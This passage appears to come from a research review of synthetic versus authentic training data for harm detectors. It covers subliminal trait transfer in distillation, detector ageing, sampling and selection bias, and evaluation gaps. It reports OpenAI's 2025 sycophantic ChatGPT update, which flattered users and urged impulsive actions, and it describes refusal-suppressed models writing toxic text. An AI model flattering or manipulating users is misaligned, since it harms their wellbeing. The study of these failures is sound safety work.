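The transfer can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it occurred with LoRA, a popular method that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of all the weights, but disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in its training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, close to the original model's 9%. The drift in *Progressive Misalignment* must work differently at least in part, since Abdel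 Sadek and colleagues trained all the weights. Their starting model also had no unsafe trait to pass on, whereas the teacher in subliminal learning already has the trait.

Paraphrasing is the case closest to commercial practice, because developers make so much synthetic data by rephrasing web text. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested whether a student model picks up a teacher model's preference for an animal from the teacher's faithful paraphrases. For dolphins, the student's preference rose by 19 percentage points when the text was about unrelated subjects, and by 18 when the text contradicted the preference. So far, the evidence for this comes from teachers and students built on the same model. Hu and colleagues cite newer work in which traits passed between different models when the training requests covered a broad range of subjects.

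Xie and Hu distinguished subliminal learning from model collapse, partly because it needs only one round and doesn't necessarily make the student worse. They also asked whether traits would last over several rounds. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) later reported that when a trait reaches the first student, it fades slowly in later students but remains present. Repeated distillation is therefore not a dependable way to remove an unwanted trait.

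### What a content filter can catch

A content filter judges examples one at a time. It can remove openly harmful answers, garbled text and labels that its judge recognises as wrong. In the main *Progressive Misalignment* runs, the model's 20 first-round answers to the training requests were safe, but its answers became unsafe as training went on. A filter would therefore have found unsafe answers to remove only if it kept checking after the first round.

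Filtering would probably help less with the harmless requests that the researchers searched for. Training on only these requests and the teacher's answers raised SORRY-Bench compliance to 83% for Qwen3 and 70% for Phi-4. Scores on StrongREJECT, which rates how harmful each answer is, reached only 24% and 21%, so many of the compliant answers were probably not very dangerous.

Such a filter also can't detect bias in the proportions. Each of a thousand biographies of female nurses is acceptable on its own, and the bias appears only when someone compares the whole dataset with authentic data. For the same reason, a filter can't detect that the generator has stopped producing a kind of abuse.

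Subliminal traits are even harder to detect, because the individual examples and their proportions can both look normal to a reader. Hu and colleagues' method searches for a prompt that would explain the dataset, and it identified the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), most other defences require the developer to know in advance which trait to look for. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model wrote the data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits.

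The filter can itself introduce bias if its judge is a model. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student learned only from the judge's scores of its attempts and saw none of the judge's writing, but in some cases it still acquired the judge's preference. The transfer was inconsistent, and the researchers did not detect it when they built a judge with the same preference on a different model.

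## Do models trained on authentic data go out of date as well?

Yes, and Johansson and colleagues applied the same caution to authentic and synthetic data. In *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026), the legal scholars Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes argue that policy debates often distinguish too sharply between the two. They point out that synthetic data gets worse when the assumptions behind it don't keep up with events, and that collected data can go out of date in the same way. Abuse has no fixed rules, so data about it can go out of date, unlike simulated games of Go, which barely age because the rules of Go don't change.

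In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, a broad early study of how non-text models age, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) trained four standard types of model on 32 authentic datasets to predict weather, flight delays, hospital delays and share prices. They trained each on a year of records, tested it after a randomly chosen delay, and repeated this thousands of times with different dates. Quality declined as the model aged in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset.

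Vela and colleagues excluded datasets with abrupt changes and models that initially predicted poorly, so sudden shocks don't explain the result. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a linear model stayed accurate. The speed of ageing therefore depends on the model as well as on changes in the world. In some cases the typical error stayed low while the errors became much more variable, so an average can hide ageing just as it can hide collapse. But all of these models predicted numbers, so the 91% figure can't be applied to harm detectors.

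### Testing abuse detectors on later posts

For text, the usual method is to compare two ways of splitting the same dataset. A random split mixes old and new posts in both the training and test sets. A time split trains on the oldest posts and tests on the newest. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, did this for five datasets in four languages. They kept the proportion of abusive posts the same in every training and test set, so a change in how common abuse was can't explain the differences. The table gives the share of abusive posts that the best detector for each dataset caught:

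| Dataset | Period covered | Recall, random split | Recall, newest posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets, racism and sexism | 33 months | 84% | 40% |
| Italian tweets, hate against immigrants, Roma and Muslims | 26 months | 50% | 31% |
| Spanish tweets, hate speech | 10 months | 55% | 42% |
| English tweets, abuse and hate | 10 days | 84% | 77% |
| Chinese posts on Weibo, sexism | 8 years | 64% | 75% |

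Recall more than halved on the 33-month dataset, while precision rose from 83% to 88%. The detector was usually right when it flagged a post, but it missed most of the newer abuse. Moderators who reviewed only flagged posts would not have noticed the drop in recall.

Much of the loss came from tweets about one television programme, the Australian cookery show *My Kitchen Rules*. The people who built the dataset had used the show as a search term, and tweets about it appeared mainly in the later period. The detector had not been trained on the contestants' names and tended to miss insults aimed at them, unless the tweet also contained words like "girls" or "blondes". Some labels are also debatable without the context of the show. For example, one tweet labelled abusive calls a contestant a horrible person and hopes for her elimination.

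The Chinese dataset covered the longest period but barely went out of date, perhaps because its builders searched for general terms such as "feminism" instead of current events. It also covered only sexism. The choice of search terms may therefore matter more than the number of years, though five datasets are too few to separate their effects.

Jin and colleagues also found evidence against another possible explanation, that the later tweets were harder to classify. They gave both test sets to OpenAssistant, a language model trained years after the tweets, without training it on the dataset. It scored higher on the newest tweets (an F1 of 0.71) than on the random selection (0.64). The newest tweets contained more swearing, which may have made them easier to classify.

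Jin and colleagues tried to make the detector go out of date more slowly by removing topic-specific words. This narrowed the gap between the two splits from 12.9 points of F1 to 9.7, but only because the score on the random split fell more than the score on the newest tweets, which dropped from 74.7 to 72.1.

A random split can also exaggerate how good a detector was in the first place. Mu, Song and colleagues (2023) tested detectors of false rumours in *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*. Many users post the same rumour in nearly the same words, so a random split puts near-copies of it in both the training and test sets. On one set of Weibo posts, a standard classifier had an F1 of 0.92 with a random split but 0.73 on the newest posts.

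Mu and colleagues then reversed the test, training on the newest posts and testing on the oldest, and the score was 0.90. On an older Weibo dataset, the reversed test scored lower than the forward test, at 0.81 compared with 0.89. If only distance in time mattered, the two directions should give similar scores, so the results probably depend on which rumours happen to recur. The gap between random and time splits therefore comes partly from ageing and partly from an inflated random-split score, but the time-split score is still the better guide to how a detector will perform after launch.

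Jin and colleagues also describe an earlier study of Italian tweets about immigrants, in which training on data from close to the test period helped a lot, but using a larger training set did not necessarily help. A detector trained on tweets from 2015 to 2017 had an F1 of 0.56 on tweets from September 2018 and 0.33 on tweets from February 2019. Retraining it on all the tweets from September to January raised the February score to 0.43, but adding the older tweets lowered it slightly to 0.41.

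The old detector's recall rose over those months, from 54% to 71%, but its precision fell from 60% to 22%, while the hateful share of the monthly samples fell from 32.5% to 8.6%. When hate becomes rarer, false alarms make up more of what a detector flags, so F1 falls even if the detector has not aged at all. This matters for the next study too.

### Twenty language models and six years of Reddit posts

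In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 existing language models and moderation tools to see whether scores on fixed, standard hate speech benchmarks indicate how well a model copes as language changes. One of their examples is "gammon", a word for a kind of ham that became a political insult in Britain.

Their first experiment used 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. F1 on hateful posts was lower in 2022 than in 2017 for 15 of the 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the best average score, but its F1 on hateful posts fell every year, from 0.76 to 0.60. Its F1 on other posts stayed at about 0.74. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely too much on older meanings of words, which appear more often in their training data.

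This experiment didn't test most of the models on posts written after their training data ended. GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, later than every post in the experiment, so none of the posts were too new for it. The explanation about older meanings could still hold, because old uses of a word can outnumber new ones even in a recent dataset. GPT-3.5 is a more direct test because its data end in September 2021. Its F1 on hateful posts fell by 0.03 between 2021 and 2022, about as much as GPT-4o's, so there was no extra drop after its cutoff.

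The mix of posts explains most of GPT-4o's decline. The paper doesn't list how common hateful posts were each year, but its scores make it possible to work this out. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, never correctly flagged a hateful post. If it labelled everything as non-hateful, its recall on non-hateful posts was 1 and its precision was simply their share of the sample. Rearranging the formula for F1 gives:

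non-hateful share = F1 / (2 − F1)

The model's F1 on non-hateful posts was 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022, so the hateful share fell from about 50% to 29%. GPT-4o's two F1 scores then determine its recall and false alarms. In this table, only GPT-4o's F1 comes directly from the paper:

| | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful share of the sample | 50% | 29% |
| Hateful posts that GPT-4o caught (recall) | 80% | 80% |
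| Other posts that GPT-4o wrongly flagged | 30% | 36% |
| GPT-4o's precision | 73% | 48% |
| GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| F1 of a detector that flags everything | 0.67 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o caught the same proportion of hateful posts in both years. If its rate of false alarms had stayed the same too, its F1 would still have fallen to about 0.63, so the changing mix of hateful and non-hateful posts accounts for roughly four-fifths of the decline. A higher rate of false alarms accounts for the rest. The 2017 figures are imprecise, because the scores are consistent with a sample of only 120 posts, 60 of them hateful.

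The posts themselves are a poor test of changes in English. They come from a dataset that Haber, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data*. About 81% of its comments are in Indonesian, and its builders filtered out most English ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues used an "English version", probably the Google translation that Haber and colleagues made for one of their tests. A translation program can turn new slang into standard English or nonsense.

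The labels also cover more than hate speech. Haber and colleagues' annotators marked attacks on any identifiable target, and 71% of the attacks were on individuals, compared with 9% on social groups. All three annotators agreed only about half the time on whether a comment was an attack.

The second experiment used 341 pairs of sentences. In each pair, the sentences had the same meaning, but the second replaced a word from the first with a new word from 2020 to 2023, such as "doomscrolling". A reliable detector should give both sentences the same label. Six of the 20 models changed their label in more than 10% of pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9%, and Google's Perspective API, a tool for scoring toxic comments, in 3%.

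These changes show that a harmless substitution can affect a detector's decision. But ordinary synonyms might have had a similar effect, and the experiment didn't test them. Judging by the scores of models that labelled everything non-hateful, only about 21 of the 341 sentences were hateful, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether detectors miss new kinds of hate.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude that models that do well on static benchmarks don't necessarily do well as language changes. They report weak negative correlations, from −0.15 to −0.28, between the models' rankings on four benchmarks and on the Reddit posts. But all the 90% confidence intervals include zero, as do those for the paired sentences, so the figures aren't evidence of a negative relationship.

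The reported correlations also don't match the paper's scores. Ranking the 20 models by their average scores on the Reddit posts and on each benchmark gives correlations between +0.66 and +0.75. Unless the researchers ranked the models differently, models that did better on the static benchmarks usually did better on the Reddit posts too. Part of that agreement comes from a few models that rarely flag anything and do badly on every dataset. *Hatevolution* is right that a fixed benchmark can't contain later forms of hate, but its results are weak evidence that detectors have gone out of date.

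### When offenders change their methods

Child protection gives a clearer example of harm that changes. Levy and Robinson were technical directors at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its intelligence agency GCHQ when they wrote *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), though they did not write it on behalf of the government. They describe two routes that online grooming can take. An offender may persuade a child to meet in person, or persuade the child to send explicit images and then, often, use blackmail to demand more. They call the second route relatively new, because mass-market social media and messaging services made it possible. A detector trained only on older cases of the first route would have had few examples of the second.

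The most widely used detection method depends entirely on past cases. Tools such as PhotoDNA turn each image into a digital fingerprint and compare it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Levy and Robinson describe this method as robust, with very few false matches. But the tools can't match a newly made image until someone finds it and adds its fingerprint, and grooming often leads to new images.

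Automated flags are also unreliable as training labels. The US clearing house for such reports received 29.4 million in 2021. Levy and Robinson say that many seem to come from images that went viral, usually because people without a sexual interest in children shared them in disgust or as a misguided joke. The UK's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports that year. Some were incomplete or turned out not to involve child abuse, and 20,038 went to local police forces, where they started or contributed to investigations. The rest weren't necessarily false, but a developer who treated every report as a confirmed case would mislabel some and would have far more examples of viral sharing than of grooming.

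Levy and Robinson are even more sceptical about AI that has access only to account activity, not to the content of messages. If a new account contacts many accounts that appear to belong to children, and most of them reject it, the owner may be trying to groom children or may be sending spam. Someone has to check before either label is safe to use.

### How a detector can shape its next dataset

Authentic datasets also over-represent the harms that moderators already know how to find. Suppose a platform has 1,000 abusive posts, 900 of a familiar kind and 100 of a new kind. Its detector catches 80% of the familiar posts and 20% of the new ones, and sends everything it flags to human reviewers who never make mistakes. The reviewers confirm 720 familiar cases and 20 new ones. The new kind makes up 10% of the abuse on the platform but less than 3% of the confirmed cases.

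The result is worse if the developer uses unflagged posts as examples of harmless content. The other 80 new posts then enter the training set as harmless, so four-fifths of the examples of the new abuse have the wrong label. The next detector learns to classify this abuse as harmless. Every post is authentic, but the loop resembles those in which one classifier labels the next one's training data. User reports can correct some of the errors if users recognise the new abuse and the platform acts on their reports.

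Researchers' datasets have similar biases, because random sampling finds so little abuse. Haber and colleagues started with about 3.2 million comments and labelled 15,000. They chose the first 9,000 from the 4% of comments that contained one of 229 words or phrases associated with attacks. They then trained a model on these and used it to help choose another 5,000 in two rounds. Half were the comments the model was least certain about, and half were those it rated most likely to be attacks. These rounds would have missed any attack that the model confidently classified as harmless.

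Only the last 1,000 comments were a random sample. Haber and colleagues put all of them in the test set, which makes it possible to estimate how much selection mattered. If the other test comments were typical of the selected ones, about 44% of selected comments were attacks, compared with roughly 7% of random ones. Selection gave the researchers many more attacks to learn from, and the model's choices made the data more varied than keywords alone would have. But finding out what the detector missed would mean relying mainly on the random comments, which probably included only about 70 attacks.

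### Loss in human chains of learning

People also learn from one another's output, and rare content can disappear in the process. In what researchers call iterated learning, one person learns a language or skill from another's examples, then provides the examples for the next learner. If a child never hears a rare irregular plural, the regular form replaces it, just as a rare harm can drop out of a finite sample.

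The psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved a more general result in 2007. They studied chains of learners who start with the same expectations, use the rules of probability to update them on the examples they receive, and choose what to believe in proportion to how likely it then seems. In the long run, the chain reflects the learners' initial expectations and retains nothing of the language it began with. Rare forms then appear only as often as those expectations make them likely.

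Loss through repeated copying is therefore not unique to AI. Human communities usually have more protection against it, because children learn from many speakers and people keep written records. People also keep encountering the world they talk about. If everyone forgot the word for a rare disease, people would still catch the disease and need a new word for it.

### What is shared and what differs

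The two kinds of data have similar weaknesses, but they differ in what another round of collection can fix:

| | Authentic data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| **Ageing** | A fixed dataset covers nothing after its collection date | A fixed dataset covers nothing after the generator's own data, unless someone adds newer information |
| **Sampling loss** | A sample can miss a rare harm, but the next sample can include it | If each new batch replaces the last, a lost harm may never return |
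| **Selection bias** | Search terms, user reports and existing detectors affect which cases people label | Prompts, refusals and filters affect which cases the generator supplies |
| **Label errors** | Annotators disagree, and automated flags need checking | The generator or judge can repeat the same mistake across many examples |
| **A new sample** | Carries information about the present | Carries no new information about the present if the generator is old |

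The last row matters most for emerging harms. Suppose a new scam appears in 0.05% of current messages. A fresh random sample of 10,000 messages would contain five cases on average and have an over 99% chance of containing at least one. A generator whose data predate the scam could include it only by accident, even if it produced 10 million messages.

Fresh authentic data has this advantage only if the new cases reach the people who label it. If an old detector recognises one in five of the scam messages and reviewers see only what it flags, they get one case on average from the same 10,000 messages instead of five.

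## Why do new forms of harm go missing from synthetic data?

A scam can be missing from the finished dataset even if the generator is new enough to have been trained on text about it, because developers also choose which harms to ask for, which examples to start from and which generated messages to keep.

### Where a new harm drops out

Generators are less up to date than their cutoff dates imply. For *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 new Korean words, dated each one and asked 21 language models to define them. The 13 proprietary models correctly defined an average of 34.7% of the words that appeared before their cutoffs and 11.1% of later ones. In a year-by-year analysis, five models defined only 13–30% of words from their cutoff year, probably because people had not yet written much using them. These were new words in general, not terms of abuse, but social media users invent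 words to get past content filters (*When Detection Fails*, 2025), so the vocabulary of abuse may change even faster.

A new harm can also go missing because it isn't on the list of harms used to generate the data. *When in Doubt, Cascade* (Nagireddy, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes a social bias detector built at IBM. The researchers asked Mixtral, an open-weight language model, for a taxonomy of biases, with the model set to always pick the most likely next word. The taxonomy had about 50 entries, including some that bias research often overlooks. Mixtral then wrote examples for each entry, so no prompt covered a bias that wasn't on the list. The paper calls the taxonomy "a point-in-time artifact" and notes that social bias keeps changing.

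A longer list of harms makes these gaps smaller, but data generated from it can still miss new forms of harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* fixed its 2,940 subcategories before generating any data, and it acknowledges that the taxonomy's level of detail limits coverage.

Official policies have gaps too. For *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents and generated more than 100,000 examples to test detectors. They warn that the dataset lacks region-specific risks because most of the documents came from Western institutions and global platforms.

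Sangfor, a Chinese security company, encountered one such risk, misinformation about territorial sovereignty, in its customers' traffic. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight openly available detectors on it, and their F1 scores ranged from 0 to 0.27. Some of the detectors' developers may not consider this content harmful. A harm list depends on what its writers consider harmful as well as which harms they know about.

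Seed examples limit the data in a similar way. When attackers find a new way to disguise harmful requests, such as rewriting them in classical Chinese, Sangfor's system applies the disguise to requests from an existing pool, which covers ten fixed categories of harm. The new data can train a detector to recognize requests disguised this way, but they won't include any new category of harm.

The generator may refuse to write examples of a harm even when the prompt specifies the right one. *ToxiLab* (2024) reports that safety training made models such as Gemma and Bloom often refuse requests for toxic text. Other models comply but write something milder. *ToxiGAN* (2026) suggests that this is why text from large language models improved hate speech detectors less than expected.

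Refusal is probably the easiest of these problems to fix. Kang and colleagues used uncensored or less restricted models, and *UniGuard* (2026) describes the same approach for another detector's training data. Further training can also work. In *When Detection Fails*, models fine-tuned on tweets swore about as often as people did, even though all the tweets had passed OpenAI's content filter.

A generator that never refuses can still be repetitive. In *&lt;think&gt; So let's replace this phrase with insult... &lt;/think&gt;*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) altered several models' internal activations to stop refusals, then had them rewrite neutral sentences and negative reviews as toxic ones, using a sampling method meant to increase variety. The human-written dataset contained 390 different insults, and the synthetic ones contained between 293 and 386. Qwen3-32B used its most frequent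 swear word 15,413 times, compared with 6,080 times for the most frequent one in the human data.

Pletenev and colleagues used each dataset to train a model that rewrites toxic text politely. Every model trained on synthetic text did worse than the one trained on human text, by up to about a third. They blame the narrow vocabulary, but the evidence for that is mixed. The largest losses came from the rewritten reviews, where adding insults often distorted the meaning. The model trained on the dataset with only 293 insults missed 37 different insults in testing, barely more than the 34 missed by the model trained on human text. Still, a generator that relies heavily on a few common insults is unlikely to write many examples of a new one.

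Finally, a labelling model can make the same mistakes as the generator. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) compares ways of checking synthetic examples before training a detector on them. With no checking, the detector was 58% accurate on human-curated test cases. When a single model criticised and revised its own examples, accuracy fell to 53%, which Mazza and Levi attribute to the model reinforcing its initial judgements. Accuracy reached 85% with a debate, in which one copy of a model defends the proposed label and two other copies must both accept it before the example goes into the training set.

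The generator and all the debaters were GPT-5-mini. Debate can expose careless reasoning, but it can't supply the meaning of a new slur if the model never learned it.

Labelling models can also miss known harms in less obvious forms. *NodeSyn* (2026) reports that mainstream chatbots often gave unsafe answers to questions about self-harm, but independent detectors flagged only 0.06% to 4.21% of the exchanges. The paper suggests that the detectors recognise explicit content and miss harm that depends on context. A new detector trained on their labels would probably miss the same kind of harm.

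### Why more data from the same pipeline doesn't help

Suppose a developer sends N prompts to a generator. Let s be the share of prompts whose topic could include the new harm, g the probability that the generator writes the harm in response to such a prompt, and k the probability that the example survives filtering with the correct label. Then:

expected examples of the new harm = N × s × g × k

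The chance of getting at least one example can't be higher than the expected number of examples. With a million prompts, s = 1/1,000, g = 1/10,000 and k = 1/5, the expected number is 0.02, so there is at most a 2% chance that the dataset contains the harm. Ten million prompts raise the expected number to 0.2, but everything else also grows tenfold, so the harm's share of the data stays the same. If s, g or k is zero, the dataset won't contain the harm however many prompts are used.

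Large runs also produce a lot of repetition. Nagireddy and colleagues generated just under a million pairs of biased and unbiased statements, and had just over 300,000 individual statements left after removing duplicates. That suggests roughly 85% of the nearly two million statements were repeats.

Raising g can help far more than raising N. If the developer describes the harm in the prompts and g rises to 1/2, the original million prompts yield an expected 100 examples. But the developer has to know about the harm to describe it.

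A test set from the same generator has the same gap, so it can't reveal the problem. If w is the new form's share of harmful traffic, then:

true recall = (1 − w) × recall on known forms + w × recall on the new form

Suppose a detector catches 90% of known forms of harm and 30% of a new form that sometimes resembles older abuse. If the new form makes up 20% of harmful traffic, true recall is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. The synthetic test contains almost none of the new form, so measured recall stays at about 90%.

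| New form's share of harmful traffic | True recall | Recall on the synthetic test | Harmful messages missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% | 100 |
| 5% | 87% | 90% | 130 |
| 20% | 78% | 90% | 220 |
| 50% | 60% | 90% | 400 |

A larger synthetic test makes the recall estimate more precise without correcting it. With 10,000 harmful examples, the 95% margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, so the developer would be confident that recall was between 89% and 91%. Measured recall would still be 90% even if the detector missed every example of the new form.

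Mazza and Levi found that a detector can score higher on a synthetic test than on a human-curated one, although they didn't test new harms. Their detector for health advice was 99% accurate on the synthetic test and 89% accurate on the human-curated one. Every model they compared did better on the synthetic health test, including models they hadn't trained, so their training method can't fully explain the gap. GPT-5-mini had the largest gap, scoring 94% on the synthetic test and 73% on the human-curated one. The synthetic cases were probably clearer, or closer to what GPT-5-mini classifies as health advice.

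Sangfor's experience shows that any test, synthetic or not, can fail to reveal a missing category of harm. The detector it deployed in March 2026 had F1 scores between 0.77 and 0.94 on six public safety benchmarks, but it caught only 42.6% of requests for help with gambling taken from real customer traffic. Ming and colleagues say such gaps come to light mainly through customers, such as a bank that reported gambling requests the detector had let through.

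### Emotional reliance on chatbots

Gambling already existed, but it was new to Sangfor's detector. OpenAI's accounts of ChatGPT in 2025 describe a harm that became more important as people changed how they used chatbots.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that automated tests had generally looked good, as had a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

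None of the tests that OpenAI ran before release specifically measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users. OpenAI researchers were working on emotional reliance, in which a user becomes attached to a chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The company also wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier.

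The August 2025 version of GPT-5 still went out before tests for emotional reliance were available. On 27 October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the company was adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, along with mental health emergencies other than suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the new tests' results for the August model and for an October update. Each figure is the share of answers that contained nothing OpenAI's policies prohibit:

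| Test | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 51% | 98% |
| Delusions, psychosis or mania (new test) | 27% | 93% |
| Threatening harassment (lowest August score among older tests) | 65% | 71% |
| Extremism (highest August score among older tests) | 93% | 93% |

OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low August scores were partly a result of the design and don't show how often ChatGPT failed in ordinary use. But the older tests also used deliberately difficult cases, and none of them would have revealed these failures.

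This example is about a chatbot's own answers, not a harm detector trained on synthetic data, so it is evidence only about the list of harms, one step in the pipeline. It also shows that a harm can stay off the list after some people in the company know about it. OpenAI mentioned its research on emotional reliance in May but didn't announce the standard test until almost six months later.

Emotional reliance is also too rare for random sampling to find many examples. OpenAI estimates that 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

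About eight months after OpenAI's announcement, *HaloGuard 1.0* listed 29 harm policies, none of them named for emotional reliance. That is understandable, because HaloGuard checks users' requests and this harm depends largely on the chatbot's replies. It also has a general policy for harms that don't fit elsewhere. But a developer who reused the list to generate training data for a detector of harmful replies would have no policy specifically about emotional reliance.

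### What a generator can do with a description

Generators can go beyond their training data by combining familiar elements in new ways, and a short description or example can supply information they lack. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the proprietary models' success rate at defining words newer than their training cutoffs rose from 11.1% to 31.2% when they saw one sentence using the word.

The models could also reconstruct new words. Kim and colleagues tested each model only on words it had failed to define, giving it the parts from which people had formed each word. The proprietary models produced the exact word 37% of the time on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 63% of the time. The models may have seen some of these words in training without learning them well enough to define them. Even so, a generator given the parts of a coded insult could plausibly write the insult without ever having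 seen it.

Mazza and Levi's method, BARRED, starts from a written policy and a few unlabelled examples. The generator lists ways in which relevant cases might vary, then writes examples close to the line between allowed and prohibited. After the debate over labels, it revises rejected examples using the judges' objections. For each policy, Mazza and Levi generated 1,000 examples and used them to fine-tune GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. Its accuracy on human-curated tests rose for all four policies:

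| What the detector had to judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a customer service agent handled repeated messages correctly | 52% | 96% |
| Whether an agent disclosed an employee's GPS location | 70% | 87% |
| Whether a research plan followed its instructions | 52% | 93% |
| Whether a text gave health advice | 80% | 89% |

A developer can therefore write a policy for a newly reported harm and train a detector without waiting for thousands of real cases. But GPT-5-mini's training data already covered GPS locations and health advice. BARRED is good evidence that a generator can apply a new rule to familiar subjects, but weaker evidence that it can write realistic examples of something that began after its training.

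Ming and colleagues tested a similar approach on real customer traffic. For gambling, they gave several language models a description of the problem and at least 30 examples, and the models wrote about 4,000 training examples. Again, the models had already learned about this harm in their own training. The detector's recall rose from 42.6% to 98.9%, and the share of harmless messages it wrongly flagged fell from 17.8% to 1.5%.

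Over about two months, Sangfor's system handled 14 of 15 new threats this way. But a description is enough only if the generator can turn it into realistic examples. The remaining threat was an attack in a language with little training data. Staff could describe the attack, but the generators wrote poorly in that language, and the system failed twice before the company's security team took over.

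Developers can also ask a generator to describe harms that nobody has reported. This is most likely to work for new combinations of familiar things, such as an old scam delivered through a new kind of app. It might have worked for emotional reliance, which OpenAI's researchers were studying before the company tested for it. But a generator can produce far more hypothetical harms than a developer can check, and it has no information about which of them people have started to cause since its training ended.

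Someone has to notice a harm before anyone can write a policy for it or supply 30 examples. That could be a user, a customer or an analyst looking through unusual traffic. The models that wrote Sangfor's gambling examples could have written them before the detector was deployed, but nobody had asked them to.

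## How well do harm detectors trained on synthetic data perform?

Synthetic data usually improves a detector when its developers have few authentic examples. The benefit shrinks as they collect more, and poor synthetic data can make a good detector worse. Detectors trained only on synthetic data usually do somewhat worse on authentic messages than detectors trained on authentic ones. There is much less evidence about how well detectors catch new harms, because nearly all the tests use harms that already existed when the training data was generated.

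OpenAI saw both a gain and a loss when it built a text moderation system in 2022. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, report that an early version classified the phrase "black women" as hateful. To correct this, they filled in templates that called some subject selfish, foolish or narrow-minded. If the subject was a group of people, they labelled the sentence hateful. If it was an object, such as a black blanket, they labelled it safe. Adding 69,000 of these curated examples raised average precision on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. (Average precision combines a detector's precision at every possible threshold for flagging a message, and a perfect score is 1.)

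Markov and colleagues also tried a much noisier synthetic dataset, twice the size of their existing labelled one. They labelled text as harmful whenever they had asked the generator for harmful text, regardless of what it wrote. Adding this data made the detector worse. They note that many earlier studies had started with only a handful of labels, whereas they already had a large, high-quality dataset, and they suspect that the noise caused the decline. The curated examples had also targeted a known mistake, which the noisy dataset did not.

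### What each kind of test can show

A detector's score depends on where the test cases come from:

| Source of the test cases | What a high score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The generator that wrote the training data | The detector learned what the generator wrote | Whether real abuse looks like that |
| Authentic messages from the same source and period | The detector works on that kind of message | Whether it works on other platforms or later messages |
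| A different dataset | It copes with other platforms and other definitions of harm | Whether it recognises harms newer than the test |
| Messages from after the training data was made | It still works on current messages | Whether it recognises new forms of harm, unless the test scores them separately |

Detectors that score well on synthetic tests can do much worse on real data. In *Synthetic vs. Gold*, Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025) trained cyberbullying detectors small enough to run on children's phones. Accuracy often exceeded 90% on synthetic validation messages, but the best detector trained on synthetic data averaged 76% on authentic messages. Mazza and Levi found a similar gap with their health-advice detector.

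Low scores on synthetic tests can be more informative than high ones, if the test cases are actually harmful. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) had language models reply to real Reddit discussions as invented users, each with a biography, interests and a harmful strategy. The researchers then tested OpenAI's moderation tool, Google's Perspective API and two versions of Meta's Llama Guard on the replies. On average, the detectors caught 31% of the generated abuse, compared with 63% of the abuse in the human-labelled dataset that supplied the categories. They caught 13.5% of the generated trolling, compared with 24% and 29% in two older trolling datasets.

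Labelling errors probably don't explain these results. In a check of 100 comments, the majority vote of five people correctly separated trolling from harmless comments 96% of the time. But some of the trolling was mild, such as a joke about K-pop stars' usernames and plastic surgery, and the detectors' developers may not have intended to block it. The test also can't measure how common such comments are. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed list of strategies may miss new ones.

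### Authentic messages from the same source

*Synthetic vs. Gold* provides the most direct comparison between the two kinds of training data. The authentic messages came from WhatsApp groups in which pre-adolescent pupils acted out bullying situations. Kazemi and colleagues gave the same situations to language models and asked for realistic conversations. They trained the same kind of small classifier on each dataset and tested it on 439 authentic messages, 30% of them harmful. Macro-F1 in this table is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless messages:

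| Training and validation data | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (label every message harmless) | 69.7% | 0.41 |
| About 3,500 messages written by GPT-4o | 70.4% | 0.45 |
| About 3,500 messages written by Llama 3 models | 75.8% | 0.67 |
| About 350 authentic messages, labelled by people | 73.7% | 0.68 |
| About 1,750 authentic messages, labelled by Llama 3.3 | 79.1% | 0.74 |
| About 1,750 authentic messages, labelled by people | 81.5% | 0.77 |

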